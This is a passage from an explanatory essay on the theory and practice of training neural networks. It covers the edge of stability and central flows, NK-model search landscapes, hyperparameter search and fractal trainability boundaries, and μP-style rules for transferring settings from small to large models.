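Networks also become simpler to describe as their width approaches infinity. Theorists can then track the population of units as a whole instead of each one, much as they treat a gas. This work revealed two kinds of training. A network's weights hardly change as it learns if engineers scale up its output, but if they scale it down, the weights change a great deal and the units specialise. Both kinds also appear in a network with only 200 units.

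The third strand is simple laws that experimenters found by measurement, such as scaling laws. The fourth is theories of individual settings. With the simplest optimiser, an engineer can double both the learning rate and the batch size, halve the number of steps, and get nearly the same training. This works because half as many steps of twice the length cover the same distance and add the same total noise. For adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight and are standard for language models, theorists derived the square-root rule instead.

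The last argument is that different systems end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can turn the same starting noise into almost identical pictures. If networks are alike because of something they share, one theory might cover many of them. However, some of the evidence that networks represent the world in similar ways depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

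Simon and colleagues do not claim to have the theory yet. Their exact solutions are for networks far simpler than a language model. Nobody can reliably calculate in advance how fast the loss will fall as a model grows. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that most averages and totals do not seem to follow a simple law. Their case is strongest where theorists have both found a law and explained it.

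### The edge of stability

One such law connects the learning rate to the shape of the loss. Imagine a model with a single weight x and the loss L = ½Sx², a valley whose lowest point is at zero. The number S is the curvature, and a larger S means steeper walls. The gradient is Sx, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new x = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

The weight approaches zero only if 1 − ηS is between −1 and 1, which requires S to be below 2/η. For η = 0.01, the limit is 200. If S is 150, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so it changes sign every step but gets closer to zero. If S is 250, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, and after ten steps it is nearly 58 times as far from zero as at the start.

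A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and theorists call the largest one the sharpness. Traditional theory implied that training would work only if the sharpness stayed below 2/η throughout. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training can work even when the sharpness reaches that limit. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 images with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, as the calculation predicts. After about 215 more steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The loss then resumed its long-term fall, with ups and downs, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or slightly above. Although the network had roughly 650,000 weights,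 the level at which its sharpness settled depended on one setting that the engineers had chosen, the learning rate.

The researchers also changed the learning rate during training. They started at 2/200, waited until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300. This is good evidence that the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down and that the network had not reached its natural level. Engineers could avoid the edge by taking very small steps, but training would take longer. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

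Cohen and colleagues could not say why training survived. The explanation came later and needs one more term in the approximation than theorists normally use. Suppose the weights swing around a midpoint w, and at some moment are a distance x from it along the steepest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the midpoint, and the second causes the swinging. The third contains ∇S, the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term makes each step reduce the sharpness a little. Since x² is positive on both sides of the midpoint, the reductions add up while the swings cancel. Larger swings reduce the sharpness more. Once it falls below 2/η, the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again.

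### Averaging out the swings

In a typical network several directions reach the limit at once. Their swings then affect each other, and the result is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, did not try to predict the individual swings. They derived an equation, which they call a central flow, for the smooth path that the weights follow on average. With one unstable direction, it is

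dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Cohen, Damian and colleagues calculated σ² from a balance. Without swings, training would raise the sharpness at a certain rate, and the swings have to lower it at the same rate if it is to stay at 2/η. Only one value of σ² does this:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The top of the fraction measures how strongly ordinary training pushes the sharpness up, and the bottom measures how strongly the swings can push it down. The formula has no constants to fit. On practical architectures, including a transformer that processes images, the equation closely predicted the smoothed loss and the path of the weights over a long period. It also predicted the average size of the swings. This is the kind of theory the gas analogy suggests is possible, because it predicts the average path of motion that is often chaotic.

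Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the flow only by informal reasoning, and they relied on experiments to show that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. The analysis also covers only full-batch training, in which every step uses all the data. Engineers almost always use smaller batches, and the sharpness then does not level off at a fixed value, though the learning rate and batch size still affect it strongly.

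Theorists filled some gaps in 2026. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a regime in which gradient descent formally approaches the central flow. *Edge Flow* (2026) lets the swings build up over time, so it reproduces the sharpness overshooting 2/η before settling. The central flow smooths this overshoot away. In November, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) compared several such equations on three architectures. The equations that accounted for the edge tracked real training far more closely than one that ignored it, although the error began to fluctuate once a second direction became unstable.

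### What the theory has been good for so far

Learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that researchers already knew. Experimenters measured the scaling laws and the edge of stability before anyone could explain them. This would be a serious weakness if the explanations were flexible enough to fit any result. It is a smaller weakness for the central flow, because an experiment could easily have contradicted its numerical predictions.

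The theory's usefulness is more doubtful. Its main practical result is a set of rules for adjusting settings as a model grows, such as maximal update parametrization, which lets engineers reuse a learning rate in wider networks. Engineers can also find such rules through experiments or toy models. Even the edge of stability, which gives the learning rate a clear meaning as a cap on sharpness, doesn't show which learning rate produces the best model. Simon and colleagues write that theory still plays little role in daily practice. In their survey, Gan and colleagues call the theoretical understanding of language models "disproportionately nascent".

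Simon and colleagues answer several objections of this kind. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning's success is recent, that experiments are now cheap and quick, and that major sciences took decades too. Another is that language models are too complicated for theory. They reply that theories of small pieces can be useful before anyone understands the whole. These are good reasons to keep trying, but they do not show that the effort will succeed. A third objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the problem, though that forecast could soon prove wrong. They also reply that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can read, whoever discovers it, and this reply does not depend on the forecast.

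The most important objection for safety is that a theory of training is too far removed from what a model does, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities, personality and goals to psychology, and they expect people to need all three. Their theory does not aim to identify what a particular network has learned. For example, an auditor could not tell from a model's sharpness or average loss whether it has a hidden goal.

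### Loosemore's claim after deep learning

Trained networks have the four features that Loosemore considered enough to make a system impossible to understand. The weights carry the effects of earlier training and keep changing, it matters which units connect to which, and the units respond nonlinearly. He might object that plain gradient descent has memory only in a weak sense, because each step depends only on the present weights. But engineers often add momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested that too. For one common form of momentum, the theoretical limit on sharpness is (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share carried over, and the sharpness rose to that level and stopped.

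If Loosemore meant that nobody can derive any regularity of such a system from the rules for its parts, this work shows he was wrong. The rule for changing each weight explains why the sharpness of the whole network stops rising and how large the swings will be. He could fairly reply that theorists had to observe the sharpness rising before they could explain why it stops. The derivation is therefore incomplete, but it still explains far more than he thought possible.

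A narrower version of his claim still holds. Nobody has derived from a training procedure which concepts a language model will form or how it will treat people, and these are closer to what he meant by an intelligent system's behaviour. But this version gives less support to his advice. He told designers to stay close to the human mind because they could not work out the right mechanisms, and training now finds those for them. A theory of loss or sharpness can help engineers set up the training, but they need to know about the mechanisms to predict what the model will do in an untested situation.

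## How hard the search for good settings is

Engineers without a theory that predicts good settings must search for them. Finding the best combination of twelve settings with ten possible values each takes 120 trials if the settings are independent, and a trillion if the best value of any setting may depend on all the others. A model from biology helps explain the cases between these extremes, and experiments on neural networks give some idea of where real systems fall.

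### Kauffman's NK model

In the late 1980s, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised a model of a genome with an adjustable amount of coupling between genes. The model applies equally well to a machine with N switches. How much each switch contributes to the machine's total score depends on its own position and the positions of K other switches. These K+1 switches can be set in 2^(K+1) ways, and Kauffman gave each combination a random value.

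A peak is a design that cannot be improved by flipping a single switch. If K = 0, there is only one peak, and an engineer can find it by testing each switch once. If K = N − 1, every flip changes all N contributions, so the scores of neighbouring designs are unrelated. A design is then a peak if it scores higher than its N neighbours. As *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013) points out, the chance of this is 1/(N + 1) by symmetry. With 2^N designs, the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1), which is 93 for ten switches and about 50,000 for twenty.

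On such a random landscape, someone who flips one switch at a time and keeps every improvement soon gets stuck. Each improvement roughly halves the number of designs that would be better. According to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, the number of improvements before getting stuck is therefore, on average, proportional to the logarithm of N, the number of switches. A machine with a million switches allows only about twice as many improvements as one with a thousand.

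Coupling does not always create extra peaks. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, separates coupling that changes how much a flip helps from coupling that changes whether it helps. If there is only the first kind, the landscape has one peak, and any series of improvements reaches it in at most one flip per switch. The second kind can leave an engineer stuck. Suppose a machine scores 5 with two switches off, 3 with either one on, and 6 with both on. An engineer who starts with both off and flips one at a time, keeping only improvements, will never reach 6. Every landscape with more than one peak contains a pair of switches like this, though flipping a third switch sometimes makes it possible to keep improving.

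Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, studied machines in which each switch depends on a fixed fraction of the others. They proved that as the number of switches, N, grows, there are exponentially many designs that score close to the maximum yet differ from each other in about half their switches. They also proved that near the very top, no series of small changes leads from one such design to another without a drop in score, which closely resembles Loosemore's "You Can't Get There From Here" trap. But if the fraction is small enough, they proved, a path without such a drop very probably exists at any given level below the top.

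In Kauffman's model, machines with many heavily coupled parts also end up with poor scores, a result he called a complexity catastrophe. Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999) showed in *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model* that the catastrophe follows from the model's mathematical assumptions and is not inevitable in evolution. For engineers, the most doubtful assumption is that each part's contribution to the score is random, because people who design a network choose parts that they have some reason to think will work together.

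### Calculation and trials

Even light coupling can make the best design hard to calculate. Wright, Thompson and Zhang (2000) showed that the difficulty depends on how the coupling is arranged as well as how much there is. If each switch depends on its K nearest neighbours in a row, a computer can find the best design in time polynomial in N. It works along the row and stores only the best score so far for each combination of settings of the last few switches. For 100 switches and K = 2, this takes a few thousand steps, although there are about 10³⁰ designs.

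If the K partners can be anywhere in the machine, the problem is still easy for K = 1. For K = 2 or more, deciding whether any design reaches a given score is NP-complete. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast method for every case exists, because it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem hard. Kaznatcheev proved that finding any peak at all, let alone the highest, can be hard. On some landscapes with K = 2, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. He studied the worst cases, though, and a typical landscape may be much easier.

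These results apply to someone who already knows what every switch contributes and has to work out the best combination. Engineers who tune a network have nearly the opposite problem, because arithmetic is easy for them but each trial takes a lot of computing. With 100 switches and K = 2, the score is a sum of terms that involve at most three switches each. A general formula of this kind has 166,751 coefficients. That many well-chosen trials, if they were free of noise, would determine the scores of all 10³⁰ designs, even if nobody knew beforehand which switches were coupled. Limited coupling therefore greatly reduces the number of trials engineers need, although finding the best design from the formula may still be a hard calculation.

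### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave a reason in 1962 to expect limited coupling in complex systems. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and only weak ones between groups. In an office building, for example, temperatures within a room even out quickly while heat passes slowly through the walls, so for an hour or so one can study each room almost in isolation.

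Herbert Simon used a story about watchmakers to illustrate why systems made of fairly independent units should be common. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, and each time the watchmaker adds one, there is a 1% chance that an interruption makes the unfinished piece fall apart. A watchmaker who has to add all 1,000 parts without a break succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A watchmaker who first builds stable units of ten parts finishes each unit about 90% of the time. Evolution and engineering should therefore both tend to produce systems made of such units, because other systems rarely get finished.

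Weak coupling between groups is not the same as none, so an engineer who tunes the groups separately will make some errors. A simple formula shows how much they matter. Let u and v be the distances of two settings from their best values, and let the loss above the minimum be

u² + v² + 2cuv

where c, between −1 and 1, is the strength of the coupling. With v fixed, the best choice is u = −cv. With u then fixed at that value, the best choice for v is c² times what it was before. Each round of tuning therefore multiplies the error by c². If c is 0.1, one round removes 99% of the error. If c is 0.9, it takes 22 rounds to do the same. Engineers can thus treat weakly coupled groups as separate and correct the errors with a second pass.

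The same distinction matters for checking a system once it is built. In *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022) count the situations a system may face instead of the settings its engineers may choose. If a machine has 20 sensors with two readings each, and its behaviour depends on all the readings together, there are 1,048,576 situations to check. If the sensors act separately, the number grows only in proportion to the number of sensors. The larger count assumes no knowledge of the design, and they expect expertise and well-chosen tests to reduce the work.

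Loosemore would have denied that a mind is nearly decomposable. In his concept-builder story, an apparently useless 1% of the mechanism keeps everything else in balance. The watchmaker story doesn't refute him, because it explains only why decomposable systems are easier to produce. Engineers need experiments to find out how many settings they have to tune together in a real network.

### Random search

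Random search is the simplest way to explore many settings at once. An engineer gives each setting a range, draws a value for each at random, trains the network, and repeats this as often as the budget allows, keeping the best result. In the same number of trials, this tests more values of each setting than a grid, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. With five settings and three values of each, a grid takes 243 trials and tests only three learning rates, while random search would test 243.

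In 2012, James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that on several image-recognition tasks, random search found networks as good as those from a grid search, or better, with much less computing. Only a few settings had much effect on any one task, so a grid wasted most of its trials repeating the same values of those settings while varying the unimportant ones. Engineers could not simply drop the unimportant settings, because different settings mattered for different tasks.

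Random search also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of settings. If a fraction p of the search space is good enough, k trials have a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k of hitting it at least once. Sixty trials therefore have a 95% chance of landing in the best 5% of the space, though how good that 5% is depends on the settings.

### Counting the directions that matter

Lourie and colleagues worked out an answer for the neighbourhood of the best settings. At the best point the loss has no slope, so in each direction it rises roughly as the square of the distance. The settings with a loss of at most y then form an ellipsoid around that point. If α is the lowest possible loss, the ellipsoid's width in each direction is proportional to the square root of y − α. Directions in which the loss doesn't rise at all do not count. If γ directions remain, the volume is proportional to (y − α) to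 the power γ/2. Random trials spread evenly over the space land inside the ellipsoid with a probability proportional to its volume, so the chance that one trial gets a loss of y or less is

F(y) = ((y − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

where β is the loss at which this probability would reach 1. The number γ is the effective dimension.

The probability that a trial comes within 10% of the best, meaning at most 10% of the way from α to β, is F = 0.1^(γ/2). Getting that close therefore takes 1/F trials on average.

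| Effective dimension | Average trials to come within 10% | Average trials to come within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

Smoothness alone therefore doesn't make random search affordable. The formula assumes a perfectly smooth bowl with a single lowest point, and at an effective dimension of 10 random search is still far too expensive for an engineer who pays for each training run. That engineer would need a method that learns from earlier trials.

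To test the formula, Lourie and colleagues did 1,024 training runs in each of three cases. They trained a language model with 33 million weights from scratch, adapted DeBERTaV3, an existing language model, to predict whether one sentence follows from another, and trained ResNet18, a network that classifies images. In each case they varied between five and eight settings over wide ranges. For example, the small language model's learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1.

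Real scores also vary by chance, so the researchers added normally distributed noise to the formula and called the result a noisy quadratic. To test the assumption about noise, they chose eight sets of settings for ResNet18, from excellent to terrible, and trained the network 128 times with each. Except with the worst settings, the scores followed a bell curve. Its width was about the same for all the better settings, roughly a tenth of a percentage point of error.

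The formula fitted closely in the region around the best settings, which covered 44% of the search space for the small language model, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. These percentages are approximate because Lourie and colleagues judged by eye the loss below which the scores began to follow the formula. But the close fit is hard to attribute to that choice, because a formula with four adjustable numbers had to match hundreds of scores.

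They then used the same ranges of settings for other networks. With seven settings, the effective dimension was 2 for ResNet18, the much older AlexNet and the newer ConvNext. With five settings, it was 1 for both DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor. By the formula, about ten random trials would be enough to get within 10% of the best for the image networks, and about three for the language models. The regular region was smaller for AlexNet (18%) and ConvNext (20%), but about one random trial in five still lands in it.

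An effective dimension of 2 means that, near the best point, only two independent combinations of the seven settings change the loss noticeably. Any of the settings might still ruin training at an extreme value. Coupling between settings can lower the effective dimension. If the loss depended on the learning rate η and batch size B only through the ratio η²/B, the two settings would be completely coupled and would supply only one direction to search.

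This is strong evidence that engineers can feasibly tune a handful of ordinary settings even when the settings are coupled. It also helps explain how they have managed without a theory, since they can find good values in a few dozen trials on a small network.

### Seventy-nine settings and many cliffs

The search becomes harder when engineers give each part of a network its own settings. Normally they choose one learning rate for the whole network. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) let the learning rate differ between types of module, such as the weights that represent input tokens and those that combine information from different tokens. They did the same for weight decay, the optimiser's own settings and the size of the random starting weights. With some multipliers for each layer, this gave them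 79 settings to tune on a language model with 50 million weights.

Plots of the loss against the learning rates of two modules at a time had sharp cliffs, beyond which training became unstable. One module's cliff could be at a learning rate a hundred or more times higher than another's, and its position also depended on the other modules in ways that were hard to predict. Random search did badly because every run failed when the search ranges were wide, and narrow ranges left out the best settings. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one, often failed too, because the usual versions assume that the loss is about equally smooth everywhere, which is false near a cliff.

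A simple local search found good settings within a budget of 5,000 trials. Each trial started from the best settings so far and multiplied every setting by a random factor between a half and two. After 100 trials without improvement, the search narrowed the range of these factors. A model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match a model with the settings the search found. Many of the gains carried over to larger models.

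The formula from Lourie and colleagues implies that if only ten of the directions among those 79 settings mattered, random search would need about 100,000 trials to come within 10% of the best, even without cliffs. Local search can do better because it uses each success to choose which settings to try next.

The search's success is also direct evidence about Loosemore's trap, at least for settings of this kind, because small changes led steadily from an ordinary design to a clearly better one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe the landscape as close to "invex", which means that the only flat points are at the lowest loss, so a search can't get stuck in a worse valley. They judged this from plots that varied only two learning rates at a time, which can't rule out traps in a space of 79 dimensions. The search found much better settings, but they may not be the best.

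The best settings also had a simple pattern. For each type of setting, Mlodozeniec and colleagues mostly calculated a module's value by multiplying one number for its type by another for its depth in the network. A network with ten module types in each of 30 layers then needs 40 numbers instead of 300. When they started from the best learning rates of this form and let the rate for every module in every layer vary freely, they found almost no further improvement. They caution that the larger space is harder to search, so they may have missed better settings. The modules may still interact strongly, as the cliffs suggest, but engineers don't seem to need a separate number for each one.

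One experiment shows that the learning rates at different stages of training can be coupled, so that tuning them one stage at a time fails to find the best schedule. The experiment divided training into 16 stages and allowed five possible rates in each, which gives about 153 billion schedules. Requiring that the rate never rise cut this to fewer than 5,000, few enough to try them all. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one. An engineer who chose each stage's rate by the loss at the end of that stage would therefore get a worse final result. A high rate early on makes progress that shows up in the loss only after the rate has come down.

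### The border between success and failure

The border between settings that work and settings that make training fail may have no simple shape at any scale. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a tiny network with 272 weights in two layers and gave each layer its own learning rate. He plotted each pair of learning rates as a dot, coloured by whether training settled down or the loss blew up. A single picture took nearly 17 million training runs. He then zoomed in on the border, doubling the magnification about 50 times, and it stayed jagged over more than ten orders of magnitude.

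Many famous fractals arise in a similar way. To draw the Mandelbrot set, one starts from zero and repeatedly squares the number and adds a constant c. The numbers stay bounded for some values of c and grow without limit for others. The border between these two sets of values is a fractal. Training also repeats one operation many times, and it can converge or diverge.

Sohl-Dickstein found fractal borders in all six of the conditions he tried, including one with small random batches and one with a single training example. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports similar borders for the type of network that language models use. It also lists the fractal dimensions Sohl-Dickstein measured, which range from 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth line has dimension 1, and a border that fills the plane has dimension 2. In a picture divided into 10,000 squares, a smooth border crosses roughly 100 squares, a border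 of dimension 1.17 about 220, and one of dimension 1.98 about 9,100. In the worst case, then, a successful trial is very weak evidence that nearby settings will also succeed.

But he chose which regions to magnify by hand, and he warns that this biases the pictures. Some stretches of the border are not fractal, such as where the first layer's learning rate is close to zero. There, only the last layer learns, and training becomes a problem mathematicians can solve exactly. The fractal also lies only on the border. Well inside the blue region, small changes in the learning rates have small effects.

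This is compatible with the regular region that Lourie and colleagues found, since they looked at good settings and he looked at the edge of failure. But the best settings usually lie near that edge. An engineer can choose a slightly lower learning rate to stay clear of it, which barely raises the loss if the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point. An automatic method that follows the slope of the loss from one set of settings to the next has more difficulty, because that slope may be meaningless near the edge.

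Fractal borders also do not show that a system has the kind of complexity Loosemore associated with intelligence. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal borders by adding a small ripple to a simple loss function with a single weight. The border became fractal once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex. So a border can be impossible to describe exactly even when someone understands every part of the system.

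### Searching within a design that already works

All the searches used small networks. The language models that Lourie, Mlodozeniec and their colleagues trained from scratch in their searches had between 33 and 121 million weights, while today's large models have many billions. A search of 5,000 trials is possible only on a small model, so these results help people building large models only if settings that work well on small models also work well on large ones.

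The score was always the loss or the error rate, which suits a search very well because it is a single number with little noise that improves gradually as the settings get better. Goertzel and Wigmore's imaginary AGI, whose score stays near zero until eight of its ten components are right, would give random search no gradual improvement to follow. Settings that make a model treat people well may be easier or harder to find than the settings for that AGI, but the gradual improvement in loss is little evidence either way.

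Researchers had also chosen these architectures because they train well, a habit that Rahimi and Recht pointed out. They would have abandoned most designs with tiny regular regions before anyone ran 1,024 trials on them. The results therefore describe the settings of designs that people already know how to tune, but Loosemore worried more about how to find such a design.

The quadratic formula is also of little help in choosing between mechanisms, because there is often no halfway point between them. Only one of the settings that Lourie and colleagues varied was a yes-or-no choice of architecture, an option for blurring images inside ResNet18. They note that such choices in effect multiply the number of low points, since each combination can have its own bowl. Ten yes-or-no choices could give 1,024 bowls, and finding the deepest is then the same kind of problem as setting Kauffman's switches.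 The difficulty of that search depends on how strongly the mechanisms are coupled, which none of these experiments measured.

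## Whether settings found on small models work on large ones

A company can train its largest model only once or a few times, so its engineers look for good settings on a small model. Copying those settings unchanged to the large model often fails. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues trained small image classifiers with layers between 256 and 8,192 units wide, and the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold over that range. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest one, or made its training diverge.

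In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu published a set of rules, maximal update parametrization (μP), that prevents most of the shift in the best settings between small and large models. They derived the rules by calculating how sums grow as terms are added, which makes μP a clear case in deep learning of theory replacing search.

### Why the best learning rate moves with width

A unit in a hidden layer of width n takes n inputs, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products:

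y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose each output y of a layer is the sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the inputs have a typical size of 1. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the sum is only about √n times as large as one product. Engineers therefore start with weights of about 1/√n, which gives y a typical size of 1 at any width n.

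Training changes the weights in a way that is not random. The gradient for each weight is its input multiplied by an error signal that the whole unit shares. Weights with positive inputs therefore move one way and weights with negative inputs move the other. When similar text comes along again, the changes all push y in the same direction and nothing cancels. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η. The change in y is then about

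Δy ≈ cηn

where c measures how closely the new inputs resemble the ones that caused the change. With c = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes y by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 4.1 at width 4,096, which swamps a sum that started at around 1. For the change to be the same at both widths, the learning rate must fall as 1/n, to 0.0000625 for the wider network.

Other parts of the network need different rules. The embedding layer looks up a stored list of n numbers for each token and adds nothing together, so its learning rate should stay the same as the network gets wider. No single learning rate works well for the whole network at large widths, because a rate low enough for the hidden layers leaves the embeddings almost untrained. μP also starts the output layer with smaller weights and shrinks the scores that determine how much a language model attends to each earlier token.

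The product ηn plays a role similar to that of V/ND in Durand's propeller tests. Two networks of different widths change at about the same speed if they have the same ηn, so an engineer can search for settings on the narrower one.

### A proxy 168 times smaller

To test the method at scale, Greg Yang's team trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They made a proxy with 40 million weights by cutting the width from 4,096 to 256, and ran a random search for settings on it. The search took 7% as much computation as training the large model. With the transferred settings, the large model did better overall than OpenAI's published model of the same size, and about as well as one twice as large.

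*Tensor Programs V* acknowledges that the models it compared differed in more than the settings being tested. The team also retrained the model with OpenAI's original settings, but by mistake gave it a different way of representing token positions. The model with transferred settings also used more precise arithmetic, because its training kept diverging at lower precision. Some of the improvement may have come from these differences.

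A smaller experiment on translation is better evidence. For the same computation, researchers could try five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions of each search, the median translation score was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 without it. The proxy helped mainly in unlucky searches, raising the 25th-percentile score from 33.62 to 35.27. When the researchers copied settings from the proxy without μP, training diverged.

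Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, compared transferred settings with the results of a dense search at each larger width. The μP settings were consistently close to the best the search found, while settings copied unchanged got worse as the gap in width grew. The networks were small and the task was artificial, which made it practical to search at every width.

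The rules also work in reverse, from large models to small ones. In a separate project, a language model with 6 billion weights repeatedly failed in the middle of training. Engineers scaled its settings down to a model with 100 million weights, reproduced the failure there, and fixed it by retuning the small model. Small experiments therefore don't always miss the failures of large systems, at least when the failure is one of training stability.

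It is not obvious why such a small proxy is enough. The large model is worth training because it performs better, so the best learning rate must stabilize at a modest width while the loss keeps improving. Greg Yang's team called the best settings a "coarse" variable and the trained network a fine detail, but they could not explain why the best settings stabilize so much sooner. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) still describes the mechanism as poorly understood. The theory predicts what happens as the width approaches infinity, but engineers rely on experiments to learn that a width of 256 is enough.

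Many developers now use some form of μP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that several openly documented language models used variants of it. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files suggest that xAI used μP for Grok-2.

### Depth, batch size and training length

μP deals with width, but engineers also make models deeper, train them on more text and use larger batches. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model adds more terms. CompleteP, a set of rules from Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, shrinks each layer's contribution as the number of layers grows. Dey and colleagues warn that stable settings are not enough. Under some rules the best learning rate carries over to deeper models, but the layers barely learn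 anything beyond small, nearly linear adjustments, which wastes the extra depth.

In December 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended these rules to batch size and training length under the name Complete(d)P. Let m_N, m_L, m_B and m_D be the ratios of the large model's width, depth, batch size and training data to the proxy's. The learning rate for hidden weights is then

η = η₀ × (1/m_N) × m_L^(α−1) × √(m_B/m_D)

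where η₀ is the best rate on the proxy and α, between ½ and 1, sets how strongly the rules shrink each layer's contribution. Suppose the proxy's best rate is 0.004, and the large model is 16 times as wide and equally deep, with batches four times as large and 16 times as much data. The new rate is 0.004 × 1/16 × √(4/16) = 0.000125. The rules change other settings at the same time:

| Setting | Proxy | Multiplier | Large model |
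|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden weights | 0.004 | 1/16 × √(4/16) | 0.000125 |
| Learning rate, embeddings | 0.004 | √(4/16) | 0.002 |
| Weight decay, hidden weights | 0.1 | 16 × √(4/16) | 0.8 |
| Momentum, as the share not carried over | 0.1 | 4/16 | 0.025 |

Each step shrinks the weights by the product of learning rate and weight decay, which falls here from 0.0004 to 0.0001. The large model trains for four times as many steps, so the total shrinkage over the run is the same. The weight decay in the last column is therefore not a mistake, though it might look like one to an engineer who read that column alone.

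Mlodozeniec and colleagues then tested whether a much more detailed set of choices would carry over. They had tuned separate settings for 13 types of module on a model with 50 million weights, despite the cliffs that made this search difficult. They used the results unchanged in a run with about 600 times as much computation. The large model reached a given loss 1.32 times as fast as one with the best shared settings, which they had transferred by the same rules. (For a model with 1.3 billion weights, at 420 times the computation, they give a speed-up of 27%.)

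This result is impressive because nobody could have searched 79 settings at the larger size. But the advantage on the proxy had been 2.3×, so much of it was lost at the larger size. The researchers could not tell whether the transfer was imperfect or whether separate settings matter less in large models. The proxy may also have been too small. When they transferred a single learning rate to a model with 483 million weights, using a proxy with 58 million weights made the final loss slightly worse, and using one with 136 million made it almost no worse.

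Complete(d)P also corrects a mistake in CompleteP, where Dey and colleagues derived the wrong embedding-layer rule for ε, a constant in Adam. Adam adds this tiny constant when it divides by the size of the gradient, to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients in the embedding layer shrink as the network gets wider, so ε has to shrink too, or it will eventually outweigh the gradient term. The correction is minor, but without it the network failed a standard check that its internal numbers stay the same size at every width. *Jais 2* (2026), an Arabic model family trained with μP, had a similar problem. Its developers found that ε was as large as the gradient term in some layers and cut it from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵.

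The rule for adjusting the learning rate to training length is the least settled. Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed that, at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls roughly as the square root of the amount of data, an exponent of 0.5. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) adopts their rules but uses an exponent of 0.3 and caps the learning rate. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), which uses another optimiser, measured 0.40, while a published rule for that optimiser gave 0.32. With 16 times as much data, an exponent of 0.5 cuts the learning rate to 25% of its original value, and 0.3 cuts it to 44%. A slightly wrong exponent can do little harm. In the *Truncate or Not?* experiments, the published exponent of 0.32 left the loss 0.45% above the lowest achievable for a model with a billion weights and 16 times the data.

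*The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the batch-size rule holds only if training has enough steps, and that longer training needs more steps. An engineer therefore can't keep enlarging the batch and rely on the rule to compensate.

### Fitting a formula instead

Engineers can also skip the theory. They train many small models, record the best settings for each, and fit a formula. The best-known example is Step Law, from *Predictable Scale* (2025). With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens, *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) gives it as

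η = 1.79 N^(−0.713) D^(0.307)

B = 0.58 D^(0.571)

where B is the batch size. For a model with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, this means a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Nobody has to change how the network starts or give each layer its own rate.

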